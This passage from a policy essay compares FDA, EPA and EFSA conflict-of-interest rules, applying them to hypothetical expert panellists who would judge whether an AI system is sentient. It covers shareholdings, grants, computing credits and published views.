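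At the FDA, the computer scientist's holding is above the exemption limits for shares both in a company that is a party to the matter ($15,000) and in other affected companies ($25,000), so it doesn't matter whether the parent counts as a party. She needs a waiver if the panel's advice could have a direct and predictable effect on the parent's finances. The waiver would be easier to justify if she were one of the few people who understood how the system worked. She could instead sell $25,000 of the shares and keep the rest.

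The EPA would apply the same criminal statute, and the exemption for interests that come from a member's job wouldn't cover her shares. She would need a waiver to take part in the discussion of this rule, but she could stay on the panel for other topics. EFSA would bar her from the panel however much it needed her, but she could join the day after selling all her shares.

**The neuroscientist.** The FDA would probably disregard her consultancy, which ended more than 12 months ago, unless it had been long and lucrative or had concerned the system under review. If her grant pays for unrelated research, such as a study of sleep in mice, it raises only an appearance issue, and the agency could authorise her to take part. If it pays for experiments on the system, restrictions on the system could end the project. The law would then count her university's interest as hers, and she would need a waiver.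 No FDA rule depends on the 30 percent.

She could serve more easily at the EPA. A rule that applied to every AI developer would probably affect her university only as one of many with AI grants, and if so, the exemption for interests that come from a member's job would cover her. She would still have to withdraw when the panel discussed her own research.

At EFSA, she would have to wait another six months if she had advised the developer on matters within the panel's mandate. Her research money is also above EFSA's 25 percent limit, assuming that all of it pays for work in the panel's field.

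Oddly, she could solve the second problem and qualify without giving up any of the developer's money. Suppose the developer provided $90,000 of the $300,000 she has received for such research in the past two years, or 30 percent. If she won another $60,000 from a public funder, the developer's share would fall to exactly 25 percent, which EFSA accepts.

The philosopher has no financial conflict under any of the three systems. FDA staff could still stop him from voting because of an intellectual conflict, as they did with Kaul and Wolfe. The EPA would probably accept him if he declared his book. He could join an EFSA panel, but he would have to sit out any discussion of the book.

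| Candidate | FDA (one developer's system) | EPA (a rule for all developers) | EFSA (one developer's system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist with $40,000 of shares | Recusal or a published waiver | Recusal or a waiver for this rule | Barred until she sells the shares |
| Neuroscientist with a past consultancy and a current grant | Authorisation if the grant is unrelated; recusal or a waiver if it pays for work on the system | Probably serves, but misses items on her own research | Barred for at least six months, and for as long as the developer's share is above 25% |
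| Philosopher with a published position | Probably serves, but staff could restrict him | Probably serves after declaring the book | Serves, but misses discussion of the book |

The philosopher would pass the conflict-of-interest screening most easily, although his vote is the easiest to predict. The computer scientist may have no opinion on the question. Screening for shares rather than opinions may still be reasonable, because experts who own no shares are easier to find than experts who have no opinion. By contrast, the Animal Sentience Committee's rules would allow all three to be members if the minister chose them. Each would declare the tie and agree with the chair when to leave the meeting.

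The results under the US rules also depend on how the regulator words its question. If it asked only whether any digital system could ever be conscious, and no decision about a company depended on the answer, the meeting might not count as a "particular matter". The computer scientist could then take part without a waiver. An official who wanted her on the panel would have a reason to keep the question abstract.

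### A private panel needs contracts

The criminal statute applies to US federal employees. If a developer, a university or a charity convened a panel, a member who hid her shares would not normally break that law, so the organiser would have to put the rules in a contract.

EFSA's penalties for failing to declare an interest, such as suspension and dismissal, would be a useful starting point because they don't depend on criminal law. A private panel's contract could presumably require members to keep their declarations up to date, agree to publication and repay their fees if they concealed an interest. A developer might have little reason to enforce the contract against a member who had hidden a tie to the developer itself, so another organisation, such as a university that hosted the panel, should have the right to enforce it.

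The government pays members of the Animal Sentience Committee £300 a day for 15 to 20 days' work a year, or about £4,500 to £6,000. If an AI company paid similar fees to a panel on its own product, the fees themselves would give every member a financial tie to the company. Paying through an intermediary would help only if the company couldn't choose the members or stop the payments when it disliked their conclusions.

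Confidentiality agreements could also prevent disclosure. An expert who has tested an unreleased model may have promised not to reveal that she worked for the developer. One reader of O'Connor and Callender's post asked how disclosure policies should treat researchers who have signed such agreements. Under the Animal Sentience Committee's rules, the member first tries to agree a public entry with the other party. If that fails, she asks for permission to tell the committee's staff in confidence, and they keep a separate register. An AI panel could adopt this rule almost unchanged, and could also exclude candidates who can't get even that permission.

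### Unlisted shares and computing credits

The computer scientist's shares are publicly traded, but many AI companies are private, so their employees and early backers hold shares that aren't. The US exemptions for small shareholdings cover only publicly traded securities. A $500 stake in a private company could therefore disqualify a member who could take part with $15,000 of publicly traded shares.

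A private panel that wanted to allow small holdings would have to decide how to value shares in private companies. It could use the price at the company's last funding round, but that can be out of date. A stake worth $12,000 at the last round would be worth $18,000 if the next round valued the company 50 percent higher, so a member could cross a $15,000 limit between meetings without buying anything. She might also be unable to sell, because private companies often restrict transfers. A simpler, stricter rule might ban unlisted shares and options in any company that the verdict could affect. This rule is an inference from EFSA's ban on investors, and it would exclude some former employees who know the systems well.

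Computing credits, which let a researcher use a company's machines or models without paying, cause a similar difficulty. Imagine a scientist with $200,000 of public money for research in the panel's field, $40,000 in cash from a developer, and credits that would cost a customer $50,000 but cost the developer only $20,000 to provide. Under a formula like EFSA's, the developer's share would be:

- 17 percent without the credits
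- 23 percent with the credits at cost
- 31 percent with the credits at the customer's price

Only the last figure is above 25 percent. EFSA's formula refers to money, so a panel that borrowed it would have to add a rule for valuing credits. The customer's price is probably the better measure, because it is closer to what the scientist would otherwise have had to pay and outsiders can check it.

Financial thresholds won't cover early access to an AI model, because that access has no price. It may still be worth more to a researcher's career than a grant, and the developer can withdraw it at any time. Panel members could at least declare which companies give them access that the public doesn't have, and on what conditions.

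### No vote "for the sponsor"

Pham-Kanter was able to count votes in the sponsor's favour because a company that applies to sell a drug wants the panel to vote yes. It isn't obvious which vote an AI developer would want from a panel on AI sentience.

If a panel found that a developer's system can't suffer, the developer would avoid restrictions and the cost of treating the system well. Eleos's founder told 80,000 Hours that people are especially bad at caring about other minds when there is "a lot of money to be made by not caring". But a developer might also welcome a finding that its system may be sentient. The finding would bring the product a lot of publicity, and a company that already has a welfare programme might gain from rules that its competitors aren't ready for. Its business customers might be less pleased. JD Supra's article treats Anthropic's statements that AI may be conscious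 as a risk for companies that use it.

The US financial rules partly cover this case, because a possible loss counts as much as a possible gain, but the effect must be predictable. A lawyer for the computer scientist could argue that a verdict's effect is too speculative to disqualify her if nobody knows whether it would raise or lower the share price. That argument would be weaker if the regulator had already announced what it would do after each verdict.

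Ties to competitors could also create different incentives on an AI panel. A member with shares in a rival drug company has a financial reason to want the new drug to fail. But AI developers often build similar systems, so a verdict on one could lead to restrictions on all of them, and a shareholder in a competitor might want the same answer as a shareholder in the developer. This suggests that a panel should ask about every major developer and count ties to any of them, even when it is assessing one company's system. Anyone who later measured bias would have to compare members' votes without assuming which answer would benefit them financially.

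### Experts with published views

The philosopher's book would be a problem on any drug panel that treated strong opinions as conflicts, but he would be a typical member of a sentience panel. People become experts on consciousness largely by defending a theory of it, and many theories imply an answer about machines. For example, someone who thinks consciousness depends on living cells has in effect already decided that machines can't be conscious, while someone who thinks it depends on how a system processes information can accept that they might be.

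EFSA's rule on members' own research would be hard to apply here. If the philosopher's argument is correct, it answers the panel's whole question, so he could avoid discussing it only by staying away entirely. Colleagues who had published the opposite view would have the same difficulty.

A panel could still ask members to declare their positions. Lin pointed out that Science already requires authors and reviewers to disclose political, religious or other beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. Religious beliefs could well affect a judgment about consciousness, for instance if a member thinks that only beings with souls can have it. But a government that asked candidates about their religion would intrude on their private lives, and some good candidates might refuse to apply. Asking for their published work and public statements on machine consciousness would be less intrusive.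 These would also be a better guide than shareholdings to how members were likely to vote.

Jobs at advocacy and research groups are hard to class as either a financial interest or an opinion. If a panel concluded that no digital system could be conscious, a non-profit that studies AI welfare might lose its donors. The Animal Sentience Committee would treat a salary from such a group as a commercial interest and publish it. EFSA's ban on employees of non-governmental organisations would probably exclude Eleos's staff, even though few people outside AI companies have as much experience of interviewing AI systems. Eleos's staff could still present their results as hearing experts.
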